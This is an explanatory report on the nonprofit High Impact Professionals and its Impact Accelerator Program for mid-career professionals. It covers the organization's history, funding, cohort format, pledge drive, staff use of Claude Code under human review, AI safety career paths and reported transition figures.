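# High Impact Professionals' Impact Accelerator Program and career workshops

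## What High Impact Professionals does and how the program began

High Impact Professionals (HIP) is a small nonprofit that helps mid-career and senior people move into work that it expects to do a great deal of good. Its main offering is the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP), a free six-week online course that people take in small groups. It also runs the Talent Directory, a searchable database of job seekers for recruiters at organizations it considers high-impact. HIP started in 2021 to help professionals do more good in the jobs they already had, and it added the career program two years later.

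HIP grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. It uses EA terms such as "cause area", which means a broad problem that someone might work on. Giving What We Can's page for donors, *High Impact Professionals*, lists HIP's cause areas as global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and reducing global catastrophic risks, which includes AI safety.

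Counterfactual impact is the good that would not have happened without a particular action. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, explains the idea with two cases. In one, a nonprofit wins a $2 million grant that an equally capable rival would otherwise have won, so the people it serves gain little. In the other, a nonprofit brings in a $1 million donation that the cause would not otherwise have received. The donation does more good unless the grant winner is at least twice as effective as its rival. HIP applies the same reasoning to careers. If someone nearly as good would have taken a job anyway, taking it achieves less than the job's importance suggests.

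HIP also encourages people to give to charity, in partnership with Giving What We Can. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to charity and advises them on where to give it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Giving What We Can General Support 2024* (2024). The 10% Pledge is a lifetime promise to give at least 10% of income to effective charities, and the Trial Pledge is a temporary version.

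### The gap HIP says it fills

Giving What We Can says HIP is needed because experienced people who want to change direction find that career guidance and community groups mostly serve students and people early in their careers, while organizations that need experienced staff have trouble reaching them. HIP drew the same contrast when it announced the first IAP in *Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2023), saying that most similar programs in EA were for a younger audience, usually students, and put less weight on action. Both accounts come from HIP or an organization that works with it, and neither includes a count of the alternatives available.

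HIP is no longer the only organization trying to fill the gap, however large it was in 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations, has launched a free four-day online bootcamp, which it advertised in *Make your high-impact career pivot*. Most of the bootcamp's participants are mid-career, with five or more years of experience.

The intended audience has stayed fairly stable since the first round. The latest call from High Impact Professionals (HIP), *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program* (August 2026), is for mid-career or senior people who do not currently work at a high-impact organization and have already thought about how to do the most good. HIP still wants applicants to be "EA-aligned", but it calls its criteria guidelines and tells people who don't meet them to apply anyway.

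### First plans: doing good from an ordinary job

HIP came out of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that researches ideas for new charities, trains founders and helps them get initial funding. Devon Fritz and Federico Speziali went through its 2021 program and received a seed grant of $100,000, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Fritz had been chief technology officer at Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity. Speziali had raised about $40,000 over two years through fundraisers he organized at his own startup.

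The founders first wanted to reach people in EA who were not looking for a new job and expected to do most of their good outside their daily work. Their examples of such "high impact professionals" were a banker who donates, a lawyer who offers free hours to charities, and an employee who persuades a company to match staff donations. They argued partly that EA organizations had too few openings. Citing an estimate that each vacancy left between 47 and 124 applicants disappointed, they thought a respected path for people in ordinary jobs could absorb many of them. The founders planned three pilots for the first year: fundraising events at companies, a service matching professionals' skills to charities that needed them, and help making donations go further through tax planning and employer matching.

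High Impact Professionals started with fundraising because the end-of-year giving season was close. *Fundraising Campaigns at Your Organization* (High Impact Professionals, 2022) reports eight campaigns at eight companies in 2021, which together raised about $240,000 that the organization judged charities would not otherwise have received. The average was about $30,000 but the median was only $3,900, so a few campaigns raised most of the money, and anyone copying the idea should expect to raise an amount closer to the median. In September 2022, High Impact Professionals published a step-by-step guide and aimed for 30 campaigns that year. Charity Entrepreneurship's *High Impact Professionals* (2023) gives a total of a little over $280,000 by August 2023. If that figure includes the 2021 campaigns, as it seems to, later campaigns added roughly $40,000.

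Alongside the fundraisers, HIP spent much of 2022 on workplace groups (EA members at one employer) and professional groups (members in one field, such as law or medicine). *High Impact Professionals (organization)*, a list of posts on the EA Forum, includes a March 2022 post on which companies had the most EA members and the most potential for new groups, and a June post announcing a directory of existing groups. HIP helped new groups get started and had consulted more than 50 by August 2023.

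Career change played a small part in this early thinking. In June 2022, High Impact Professionals (HIP) described how people in the private sector could do good by giving money, giving time and skills, or using their influence inside their company. It presented moving to an EA job as the furthest step in giving time and skills. HIP suggested volunteering as a way to try such work first, and said it had seen volunteers go on to make the switch.

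### The move to careers

High Impact Professionals (HIP) changed direction in steps over about seven months. At the end of September 2022, it began a trial of recruiting for a few EA organizations with fully remote vacancies, looking for candidates they would otherwise have missed. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had promised money to many EA projects. HIP itself had received a Future Fund grant that May. HIP's *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees* offered to match people who had lost their funding with new jobs and asked them to enter their details in a talent directory. A month later, HIP opened the sign-up form to anyone in EA who wanted a high-impact job.

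HIP launched the finished version of its talent directory in April 2023 with about 600 candidates, according to its *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers*. Recruiters can filter candidates by cause areas of interest, years of experience, budgets and teams managed, and familiarity with EA. Anyone can browse a public version, while approved recruiters get a password-protected one with more candidates and features. Separate lists cover people who want to join a board, volunteer, or find a co-founder.

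The directory grew from more than 3,000 people and 194 recruiting organizations at the end of 2024 to over 4,500 people and over 290 organizations a year later, according to High Impact Professionals. Size alone is of limited use to an employer, and HIP has added a filter for "Top Candidates", people recommended by another organization, for example because they reached the final stage of its hiring. By September 2025, about 40 organizations had shared more than 200 such names, and High Impact Professionals (2025) knew of 22 hires through the directory. The true number of hires is probably higher, since HIP relies on employers and candidates to report back.

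Fritz and Speziali led the first IAP, which ran from 29 May to 7 July 2023. Nineteen people took part in four cohorts, the small groups that meet each week. HIP wanted each of them to finish with a good answer to the question "What do I do next?" and to have taken a first step. At that point the step could just as well be a donation or volunteering as a job application, so the pilot kept much of the original plan.

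HIP explained the change in November 2024, when a reader of its funding appeal asked about earlier results. It replied that, after trying various strategies, it had found that "on the margin, talent holds the most transformative potential today", meaning that an extra hour or dollar would do more good in talent work than in fundraising. HIP gave no figures comparing the two. Its explanation fits reasonably well with what it had published by then. Fundraising had slowed after its first season, and HIP credited the pilot with five career transitions, its term for moves into roles it judges high-impact. But the explanation left out the FTX collapse, which had led HIP to start collecting candidates' details.

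In a comment on High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program*, a funding appeal, Tony Gao objected that if more people want high-impact jobs than there are jobs, a program that prepares more applicants adds to a surplus. This is close to the founders' own argument of 2021. Nina Friedrich, HIP's executive director, answered that organizations still struggle to find exceptional candidates for mid-career and senior posts, and that the best applicant is often much stronger than the next. She added that participants also start organizations, join boards or found companies so they can donate the proceeds, none of which uses up an existing vacancy. Her second point is stronger. The first rests on HIP's experience, and if it is right, most of the benefit comes from the few participants who are clearly better than whoever else would have got the job.

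### Talks, webinars and one-to-one help

There is little record of HIP's teaching outside the IAP. HIP's posts on the EA Forum go back to October 2021, and none announces a career workshop series before the IAP or a separate career-advising service. HIP did hold one-off events and give some individual help to people with a particular project.

The earliest talk on the list is from March 2022, when Speziali spoke to Effective Altruism Toronto in a series featuring founders from HIP's incubator. According to Effective Altruism Toronto's *High Impact Professionals w/ Federico Speziali* (2022), he explained how and why HIP worked and then took questions. Anyone could come without preparation, though he particularly hoped to meet working professionals and people thinking of starting a workplace or professional group. HIP's practical work at the time, including its one-to-one help, focused on workplace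 fundraisers. In September 2022, it invited people considering a campaign to contact Speziali for individual support.

High Impact Professionals and Giving What We Can held two webinars in the autumn of 2024, when the IAP was already well established. The first, *Effective Giving as a High-Impact Career Path*, on 23 October, addressed two common worries, that giving is unaffordable and that donations achieve little, and ended with questions. The second, announced in *Effective Giving & Impactful Careers* (Rayton and Friedrich, 2024), was planned for 28 November and covered how to encourage giving among friends and colleagues, including through company fundraisers. Both were open to people new to the subject, but they focused on giving and offered little help with a job search.

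HIP's more recent webinars are for people deciding whether to apply to the IAP. Staff describe the program and answer questions. High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA* lists two webinars on 18 February 2026. HIP scheduled two more for 17 September, one early and one late in the day (UTC).

### Money and staff

Three grants made up $620,000 of the $680,000 that HIP had raised by August 2023, when it had a team of three. They were the $100,000 from its incubator, $320,000 from the Future Fund in May 2022, and $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in March 2023. Open Philanthropy's *High Impact Professionals General Support* lists the directory and the accelerator as the work the grant supported.

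In November 2024, HIP had enough money to last until February 2025 and said it needed at least $136,000 to keep its two staff, an executive director and a director of operations, for another year. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $251,110 over two years. Good Ventures' *High Impact Professionals* (2025) gives the award date, and Open Philanthropy's *High Impact Professionals General Support 2025* (2025) confirms the amount.

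In its summary of 2025, HIP says a grant from Coefficient Giving extended its funding by two years. This is very probably the same grant, since Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name and the length matches, although HIP gives neither an amount nor a date. The grant comes to about $125,500 a year, less than HIP's minimum budget of late 2024, so HIP has also needed other donors. In 2025 it listed EA Funds, its incubator's seed funding network and individuals among its past supporters. Giving What We Can also accepts donations on HIP's behalf, but it does not evaluate individual charities, so its listing of HIP is not an independent check on HIP's results.

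HIP ran its programs in both 2024 and 2025 with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, which was possible because volunteers lead almost all the cohorts. Friedrich, who has a doctorate in mathematics and worked as a software engineer and strategy consultant, led the organization, and Clark Wisenbaker ran operations. A single round of the IAP involves about 350 tasks. High Impact Professionals' *Claudifying program operations at HIP*, from August 2026, describes how staff have more recently begun handing the routine ones to Claude Code, an AI coding agent. About 11% of the tasks were mostly automated by then, though a person still checks and sends every message. Rounds had grown from 30 participants in 2024 to more than 100.

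The paid team has started to grow too. In July 2025 HIP advertised for a director of programs in *HIP is hiring a Director of Programs*. It filled that role and also hired a director of marketing, to add capacity from 2026. In autumn 2026 HIP announced that it would grow from 5 people to around 14 over two years, starting with four vacancies. That would take far more money than HIP has had so far. Nine more people at $60,000, the lowest salary in the notice, would cost $540,000 a year, more than twice the 2025 grant.

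One of the four recruits, a director of operations, will begin by setting HIP up as an independent nonprofit. Until now it has worked under a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, a charity that lets smaller projects use its legal and tax-exempt status. Another recruit will choose who gets into the IAP, the step that HIP says currently limits how many people it can help.

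## How a program round works, from application to follow-up

The latest round of the Impact Accelerator Program runs from 26 October to 6 December 2026. Applications closed on 20 September, which left High Impact Professionals (HIP) five weeks to choose participants, find cohort leaders and sort everyone into groups. HIP advertised it as the last round until 2027.

### Getting in

HIP accepts applicants from any country or time zone. For the pilot, High Impact Professionals (2023) wanted people with at least a few years of work experience who had not yet taken many significant steps toward doing good. The current guidelines leave out the second condition, so people who already donate or volunteer also fit. Would-be founders use the same form and select the Entrepreneurship Track, which Friedrich, Wasteson Wallén and MacLean (2026) introduced in *Announcing the IAP Entrepreneurship Track*.

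HIP's call for applications gives no acceptance rate. The best hint of demand is attendance at the webinars for people thinking of applying. The event page for High Impact Professionals' *Impact Accelerator Program Webinar* lists 224 attendees for one of the two sessions in February 2026, about twice as many people as a round now takes.

Applicants do a test task, which staff mark after an automated tool replaces each name with an anonymous label. High Impact Professionals (HIP) says nobody on the team sees the names until the marking is finished. This stops a familiar name, or a guess about someone's background, from affecting the mark. HIP does not explain what the task involves or how much it counts toward the final decision.

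HIP is selective partly because admitting weaker participants could drive away the strongest, which Friedrich (2025), in *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)*, described as the main danger. She calls this a theory. Experienced people have little spare time, and they come partly to meet others as capable as themselves. As evidence, she reports that the most common comment after the first week is about the high calibre of the group. That fits her argument but hardly tests it, since HIP has not reported on a round with looser admission.

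Being this selective takes a lot of staff time, and selection is now the program's bottleneck. Staff also have to arrange facilitators during the same weeks, which makes the bottleneck worse.

### The weekly work

High Impact Professionals says participants spend two to three hours a week working alone and an hour and a half in an online session with their cohort. That is 21 to 27 hours over the six weeks, not counting one-to-one calls or optional sessions. The plan for the 2023 pilot called for 15 to 21 hours.

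Participants first survey the paths open to experienced professionals and work through their main uncertainties to identify their best options. They then write an action plan with concrete steps and begin carrying it out before the program ends. By the last week, each person should be able to say how they can have the most impact with their career and what they will do next.

The pilot was organized differently, with two weeks each on a refresher of EA ideas, paths to impact, and whatever was holding participants back, in that order. HIP planned to adapt the material to the barriers people named in their applications. The refresher no longer appears among the main topics, and much of the course now covers planning and taking action. Personal barriers are now the subject of the weekly group sessions.

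HIP outlines each week in the FAQ on the program's web page. The readings and exercises are in a workbook. In a 2024 funding pitch on Manifund, a website where people seek donations for projects, HIP listed this content as one of the program's four pillars, along with the cohort sessions, the international network and the support afterwards.

HIP promised in 2023 to publish the program's materials. After High Impact Professionals (2024) opened applications for that year's summer round, a reader asked for them, and HIP answered that it was seriously considering a wider release. According to its summary of 2025, it released a public version that year, called the Career Planning Workbook. Friedrich has since said that the latest version is free on HIP's website. Anyone who wants to copy the course, or to see whether the exercises suit them before applying, can start with the workbook. HIP's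 co-founder Devon Fritz also published a book in January 2026. In *Announcing The High-Impact Professional's Playbook*, he described it as partly a way to attract applicants to the IAP and partly a replacement for it.

Participants start with small actions, such as adding a personal mission statement to their LinkedIn profile or writing to people who work at high-impact organizations, and take bigger steps later. These early tasks involve other people, which makes them a little harder to put off than private reflection. Friedrich says HIP shows participants the whole plan at the start and makes each week build on the one before, so that missing a week is "more painful". Participants also post their successes in a channel on the program's Slack.

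High Impact Professionals (HIP) reports a drop-out rate of 1.5% for 2025, which would be about three people if the year's total was close to the 200 that HIP expected. HIP does not define dropping out, so the figure may not count people who stopped attending without telling anyone. The rate is still very low for a free course that people fit around a job. Careful selection and small groups probably both help, but the figure does not show how much each contributes.

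### Inside a cohort session

Each cohort has five participants and a trained facilitator, who is usually a volunteer. Many cohorts run in parallel, and a round of more than 100 people needs at least 20.

The first session begins with a short introduction to the program and the people in it. Participants then talk in pairs in breakout rooms. HIP puts these conversations first because the later sessions depend on people trusting each other enough to discuss things they might not tell a colleague, such as worries about money or status. Without that trust, a group is likely to discuss interesting ideas that bring nobody closer to a new career, according to *Strategies for promoting giving pledges* (Moore, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

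From the second week, the sessions follow a format that HIP calls a mastermind session:

1. One participant takes the "hot seat" and describes their biggest barrier or uncertainty.
2. They give the others the background they need to understand it.
3. The group suggests ideas and possible actions, while the facilitator keeps the discussion on track.

Everyone in the cohort gets a chance to present. Each of the five people could present in one of the five remaining weeks, though HIP does not say it divides the time this way.

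In an invented example, a logistics manager wants to work for a global health charity but has applied for five jobs without getting an interview. She tells her cohort that she can't move to another city and could accept a pay cut of up to a fifth. One member thinks her CV hides the size of the budgets she has managed. Another suggests asking two people who already have such jobs how they got their first interview. A third suggests offering to do a short, unpaid supply chain project for a charity, which would give her a reference from inside the field. She decides to rewrite her CV and message the two people before the next session.

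A weakness of this format is that most of the people giving advice have never been hired by a high-impact organization, since HIP looks for people who do not work at one. They can spot a poorly written CV or an excuse, but they may know little about what a particular charity or research group wants. The facilitator and people from outside the cohort can fill some of that gap.

### Calls, optional sessions and volunteering

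HIP encourages participants to meet people outside their own group. Each participant has a slide in a shared deck with a short biography and their goals, and a weekly message prompts them to book a call with someone new. They can also arrange one-to-one calls with facilitators, and some meet in person at EA conferences. The slides and weekly message are probably the easiest parts of the program for others to copy.

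Other sessions are optional and depend on what participants need. They may cover job searching or networking, or bring in recruiters from high-impact organizations. Friedrich advises organizers to make every 15 minutes worth a busy person's time and to let people choose the support they want. Someone who already knows which job they want may get more from a recruiter's advice than from another discussion of career options.

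Participants can volunteer to try a field before leaving their job. HIP keeps a document where organizations can look for skilled volunteers from the program (High Impact Professionals, 2025). Organizations with vacancies can also send HIP their job descriptions and receive the profiles of suitable participants. People who complete the program get a mark on their Talent Directory profile, so employers can see that they have taken active steps toward a career change.

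### The pledge drive

In the second week, HIP also invites participants to take either the 10% Pledge or the Trial Pledge. The workbook introduces the idea, and email reminders follow. HIP opens a discussion on Slack, where people who have already pledged explain why and others can say what might persuade them.

HIP then sets the whole round a target of new pledges from about 10% of participants. If the group reaches it, the next target is to beat the record of all earlier rounds. Anyone who pledges can announce it on Slack and add a symbol to their Slack status, and HIP regularly posts the running total. Moore and colleagues credit this mix of community, celebration and competition with new pledges from over 20% of participants on average, though their evidence for the effect of competition is anecdotal.

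Friedrich says a practical reason for including the pledge drive in a career program is that it gives the group an early success to celebrate. Participants can decide to pledge on their own, while most job changes depend on an employer and happen months after the sixth week. She estimates that new pledges account for only about a tenth of HIP's overall impact.

HIP says that the target is shared and singles nobody out. That is only partly true, because the status symbols show who has pledged and so, roughly, who has not. Participants may also hope that HIP will recommend them to employers, which could make the invitation harder to ignore. HIP has not reported that anyone felt pressured. An organizer copying the drive could keep the group total and drop the individual symbols, though this would lose some of the visibility that HIP thinks makes the drive work.

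### After week six

Support continues after the program ends, because few people can find and start a new job in six weeks. In 2024, HIP offered each cohort two more sessions, followed by monthly meetings for all past participants. It later described cohort follow-ups one and two months after the end, presumably the same two sessions. On that schedule, the current groups would meet again in early January and early February 2027. HIP also surveys participants, starting at six months, to find out what they went on to do.

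### Running a round

HIP has a list of about 350 tasks for each round, from marketing and selection to following up on results, and every task has a due date. By August 2026, HIP had mostly automated about 39 of them (11%). The work is heaviest just before the round starts, when staff have to settle the cohorts, set up shared folders and calendars, and send welcome emails, all on the same two days. Matching people to cohorts alone used to take two days.

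Some of the automation deals with small problems that grow with the number of people. About 130 people can edit the slide deck in which participants introduce themselves, so someone is bound to fill in the wrong slide or move one by accident. Software now finds and fixes these mistakes. When a participant drops out, staff have to update 15 internal systems, and they never remembered all of them when they did this by hand. They can now make about 95% of the changes with one click.

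High Impact Professionals (HIP) left email sending out of the code, so Claude cannot skip the human check on its drafts. HIP sometimes finds this rule annoying and may change it later, but says it has prevented mistakes several times. Staff also make the decisions that depend most on judgment. In the weekly round of job referrals, for example, Claude collects requests from employers and drafts the emails, while staff decide whom to recommend. HIP says it now makes three to four times as many referrals in about the same time.

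HIP advises other organizations to start with the list of tasks, which it thinks is worth having even if they automate nothing. It then advises them to automate one case they understand well, write the instructions where the task is kept, and add exceptions as they come up. Most of HIP's team use Claude on plans that cost $40 per person a month, so subscriptions for a team of five cost at most about $200 a month. The staff time spent building the tools costs more, but HIP has not estimated how much.

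One reader asked whether some of the work was just becoming less visible. At 11%, staff can still understand each automation fairly well. With many more automations, staff might spend their time repairing them whenever a form, folder or someone's job changed. The reader suggested counting the minutes people spend on each round, including reviews, exceptions and repairs. Friedrich replied that HIP does not measure this exactly and looks mainly at how much it gets done with the same resources. She added that changes of this kind had also broken the manual process. The written list of systems to update was often out of date, whereas Claude can now point out a related system that staff might have missed.

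The reader accepted that a fair count should exclude maintenance HIP would have needed anyway. Friedrich's answer is convincing on that point, but it doesn't show how much staff time each round saves. HIP's best figure is the rise in referrals, which counts recommendations sent, whether or not they led to jobs. Anyone copying the system would benefit from recording their hours before automating anything, because they can't measure a baseline afterwards.

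### The self-guided version

In 2025, alongside a round of the IAP, HIP piloted the Career Impact Track, a format that needs far fewer people to run. Participants go through the same workbook as in the IAP, but on their own, without a cohort or individual advice. They get a weekly email, can ask HIP to pair them with a partner who helps them stay on track, and give feedback at the end.

Moore and colleagues report nine new giving pledges from the pilot in one place and 11 in another, and HIP's memo later that month gives 11. They say about 3% of participants pledged, which implies that between 300 and 370 people took part. The rate in the IAP was at least six times as high. Some of that difference probably comes from the IAP's group sessions and more active pledge drive, but HIP also selects IAP participants carefully, so they may have been more willing to give from the start.

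As of September 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) had not confirmed any career transitions from the pilot. It was too early to call the pilot a failure, since most IAP participants who change jobs do so months after finishing. HIP's later summary of 2025 describes the track as a more scalable complement to the IAP but gives no separate figure for career changes through it. In autumn 2026, HIP advertised for someone to launch new programs and said the first could be a self-guided one open to anyone.

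## Choosing a cause and a path, including AI safety

HIP helps participants choose both a problem to work on and a way to work on it, but it doesn't tell them which problem matters most.

### What cause neutrality means

HIP calls itself "cause neutral", meaning it does not favor any one cause area. Someone worried about factory farming and someone worried about AI take the same course and leave with different plans. People in EA also use the term for someone who picks a cause purely by how much good they could do there.

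HIP's neutrality is limited because it works within three broad cause areas and decides which roles count as high-impact. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who donated to HIP's 2024 Manifund appeal, called the results extremely impressive but wasn't sure how far he would agree with HIP's definition of "high-impact", and asked what exactly it was. Friedrich answered that she looked forward to discussing it with him, but her reply didn't define the term.

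HIP also has to compare causes when it measures its own results. It estimates the yearly impact of each participant's new role and adds the estimates together, which means weighing a job in animal welfare against one in AI safety.

### HIP and Successif

Successif also serves mid-career and senior people, and it started advising them in May 2022, a year before the first IAP. A reader of Successif's June 2023 introduction asked how it related to HIP. Someone from HIP's side replied that Successif put most of its resources into AI and longtermist work (work meant to protect the long-term future), while HIP favored no cause. The respondent also saw "decent overlap" between the IAP and Successif's programs, especially in peer support and in helping people past barriers. HIP had announced its new programs only weeks before, and Successif said it did not yet know how the services would differ.

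They differ more now. In mid-2023 Successif still covered six areas, including climate change and global health. Of the 102 former advisees it described, 44 had expressed interest in global health and development when they applied, and 38 in AI safety. That October, Successif announced in *Join our AI program to help mitigate the catastrophic risks of AI* that it would reserve one-to-one advising mainly for people in a new AI program. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Career Advising* listing now places Successif's service under AI safety and policy.

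Successif offers more specialized help than HIP for someone already set on AI safety. According to Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* (2025), its advisers comment on application materials, hold practice interviews, point out skill gaps and connect people with openings, for as long as the move takes. Successif has also published part of its database of AI roles, which lists the skills each role needs and common interview questions. HIP offers a fixed timetable and a small group that expects to hear about progress, which may be more useful to someone who knows which jobs to apply for but keeps putting off applying. Both services are free, so cost doesn't prevent anyone from using both.

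HIP suits undecided people better than Successif does. They can compare AI safety with global health or animal welfare alongside people who have chosen different causes, and they won't need a new program if they decide against AI. Successif's early advising included exercises in comparing causes, but by late 2023 it was warning that it might refer people elsewhere if they were outside its AI program.

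### The paths on offer

HIP asks participants to consider how they could use their skills, money and network. The most obvious way to use skills is to take a job at a high-impact organization, though Friedrich says many of the paths lie outside nonprofits. HIP also encourages people to look beyond a few famous employers, at options ranging from "high-absorbency" paths, which have room for many people, to narrow and very selective ones.

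People who can't or don't want to leave their jobs can volunteer their professional skills (an accountant might set up a charity's budgeting system, for example), advise an organization, or join its board. In 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) included board members among the people it had helped into "high-impact roles", so a career transition in HIP's sense doesn't have to involve a new job.

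One of Successif's clients shows how these paths can connect in AI safety. The client volunteered for four organizations, offering experience in managing people and evaluating impact. The commitments ranged from one two-hour workshop to an hour a week for three months. None of the four had advertised the work, which the client found by networking and offering each organization help with a specific need. An AI safety organization later invited the client to join its advisory board. Successif presents this as a success story, so it shows that this route can work but not how often.

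Giving suits people who earn well or whose current job would be hard to replace. Founding to Give, which means starting a company to donate much of the proceeds, is more ambitious and riskier. Participants can also found a charity, or a company whose product does good directly.

### AI safety in the program

Little of the IAP's public material is specifically about AI safety. High Impact Professionals listed no AI safety unit in its outline of the 2023 pilot or among the topics in its August 2026 call. The Opportunities Board's May 2026 listing put the program under "Building effective altruism" and "Global priorities research". Applicants can check the free workbook, but they shouldn't expect six weeks of instruction in AI safety. For AI policy content, Successif has pointed people to courses from GovAI and BlueDot.

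HIP's latest call lists ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers, among the organizations former participants have joined. It doesn't specify how many joined, or whether they were trainees or staff. The role matters to an applicant because a training place is a temporary step toward a research career, while a staff job could suit someone with a background in management or operations.

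### A return to AI safety after three years

The fullest public account of an AI safety career after the IAP is in the late-2024 funding appeal from High Impact Professionals (HIP). HIP chose the example itself and does not name the participant.

The participant had worked in AI safety before taking three years off to focus on meditation. They regained their motivation during the IAP, and called HIP's support pivotal in clarifying their goals and restarting their job search. They then won a contract with Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to forecast AI risks and plan for different scenarios, which the office had not previously planned to explore. The participant thought the work could have influence beyond Utah, since other conservative states might copy its AI rules. Later they co-founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or deserve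 moral consideration.

Utah's legislature created the office in May 2024, and it formally opened that July, according to Government Technology. It is part of the Utah Department of Commerce, studies how people use AI in the state, recommends changes to the law, and lets companies test AI products under supervision. Because the office was only a few months old, it probably had fewer settled plans than an established agency, which may have made it easier for a contractor to introduce a new subject.

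This participant already knew the field, so the case is better evidence that the IAP can restart a stalled career than that it can bring a newcomer into AI safety. The participant is well placed to judge what prompted their return, but can't know whether they would have returned a few months later without the program. HIP says the participant later co-founded Eleos AI, but doesn't claim that the program led to this.

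### The Entrepreneurship Track

HIP opened applications for a separate founders' track in May 2026 and first ran it in the round that began on 13 July. Friedrich and colleagues say they created it because some of the biggest impact from the first eight rounds came from participants who started organizations.

People on the track do everything in the ordinary IAP and also join a community of would-be founders, led by someone experienced in high-impact entrepreneurship. They get help comparing types of organization, choosing a problem and writing a founder's action plan, and HIP introduces them to incubators and advisers. Applicants don't need a finished idea or a co-founder. When a reader asked who would lead the track, HIP said it was still deciding but expected to choose founders, including some from earlier rounds.

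The evidence for the track is that former participants had founded 15 organizations, eight independently and seven after going through an incubator. Their causes include AI safety, global health, animal welfare and alternative proteins. HIP also breaks them down by type:

| Type of organization | Number |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit working directly on a problem | 8 |
| For-profit working directly on a problem | 3 |
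| Founding to Give company | 7 |
| Total | 18 |

The types add up to 18, three more than the stated total, and HIP doesn't explain the difference. It mentions that three more people or teams had won places at Charity Entrepreneurship, the incubator HIP came from, and would start later in the year. HIP may have included them in the breakdown but not in the total. It may also have counted some organizations under two types.

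These founders all came through the ordinary program. HIP says it had not marketed the IAP to founders, written material for them or put them in their own groups. Their record is a good reason to expect demand for the track, but it isn't evidence that the extra support helps. HIP gives no figures on how many of the organizations are still running or what they have achieved. This matters most for the seven Founding to Give companies, which do little good by HIP's standard until they make money and donate it.

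The track is meant to lead into incubators rather than compete with them. Some earlier participants used the IAP to prepare for Charity Entrepreneurship or for Catalyze Impact, which supports new AI safety organizations, while others founded organizations without further training. One reader assumed that covering AI safety set the track apart from Charity Entrepreneurship and asked how else the content differed. High Impact Professionals cited community support and a structured way of dealing with personal obstacles, but did not mention any AI safety teaching.

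### Are there already too many applicants?

Tony Gao objected that training more applicants adds to a surplus. A donor called Jason replied on Manifund that the surplus is mainly of people in their twenties and that experienced professionals are scarcer. Recent evidence from AI safety mostly supports Jason's view, though it is less encouraging for people whose experience comes from another field.

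MATS Research, which runs MATS, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said there were many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors properly, so organizations look for people who can work independently from the start. Some interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, since experienced engineers are better at spotting when AI-written code is badly designed. In governance, the main shortage was of people with direct experience of government, which a former civil servant would already have. MATS Research calls its findings a synthesis of impressions, and it did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work.

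Job advertisements show the same preference. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June. About 46% had an explicitly senior title, such as director or chief of staff, and 6% were open to people early in their careers. The sample excludes organizations without public job feeds and jobs that aren't advertised. These figures also don't settle Gao's point, because a senior vacancy may still attract far more good applicants than the organization needs.

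Successif says AI safety jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, and sometimes more than a thousand. Employers can still face a shortage of suitable applicants, especially when they want a rare combination of skills.

Seniority in another field is often not enough to move into AI safety. MATS Research found that the scarcest senior people are researchers who can set a direction and mentor others, a role an experienced marketing director can't fill. Many IAP participants have a better chance in operations, management and policy. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* (2026), based on seven interviews and one written reply, reports a shortage of senior people for such work. Several interviewees thought a capable senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks. One organization had hired someone with no background in the field, who soon made the organization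 much more efficient.

The same interviews suggest that outsiders struggle to get into the field. Personal connections were the most reliable route, and hiring managers sometimes found it hard to judge experience from consulting, government or industry. The sample is small, and the people who ran the project acknowledge that they were more likely to see a problem because they were trying to enter the field themselves. In the comments, one reader doubted that newcomers could learn enough in weeks without a lot of mentoring. Another, who runs a career bootcamp, was surprised by the reported shortage because the bootcamp attracts many accomplished professionals interested in AI safety. If that is typical, part of the problem is that employers and experienced candidates don't find or trust each other.

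HIP can help with that through introductions and referrals, but the IAP alone gives an employer limited evidence about a candidate. MATS Research found that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked with a candidate or hearing a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. A group of five people discussing their careers for six weeks can't provide either. A participant aiming for AI safety would do well to start a small volunteer project with an organization in the field during the program, so someone there can later vouch for their work.

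Friedrich's answer to Gao also relied on founders creating jobs. Some participants have done this, and each of the 15 organizations gives at least its founder something to work on. But a new AI safety organization also needs experienced people to lead research and supervise staff. Unless its founders can do that themselves, it has to compete with existing organizations for the same small group of people.

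## Counting participants and judging the reported results

By August 2026 the IAP had taken in 569 people, and HIP counted 97 of them (17%) as having moved into high-impact careers. This share was about half what HIP had reported two years earlier.

### The running totals

High Impact Professionals (HIP) updates its totals when it opens applications or asks for money. The first row below comes from its 2024 funding pitch, and the others from its calls for applications. The last column covers people who have not made a career transition but are, in HIP's words, taking concrete actions toward one.

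| Date | Rounds counted | Participants | Career transitions | Share | Taking concrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 2 | 49 | 16 | 33% | 16 |
| Late 2024 | 3 | 95 | 26 | 27% | 43 |
| Spring 2025 | 4 | 143 | 38 | 27% | 70 |
| September 2025 | 6 | 284 | 55 | 19% | 139 |
| February 2026 | 7 | 359 | 76 | 21% | 167 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 359 | 79 | 22% | 160 |
| August 2026 | 9 | 569 | 97 | 17% | 215 |

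The share could fall even if the program is not getting worse, because most career changes happen months after a round ends. The August 2026 total came out within days of the end of round nine, and round eight had finished only in May. Those two rounds account for 210 of the 569 participants. If none of the 210 had changed careers yet, all 97 transitions would belong to the first seven rounds, giving them a share of 27%. In May, HIP had already counted 79 transitions from those seven rounds, so their true share is probably between 22% and 27%.

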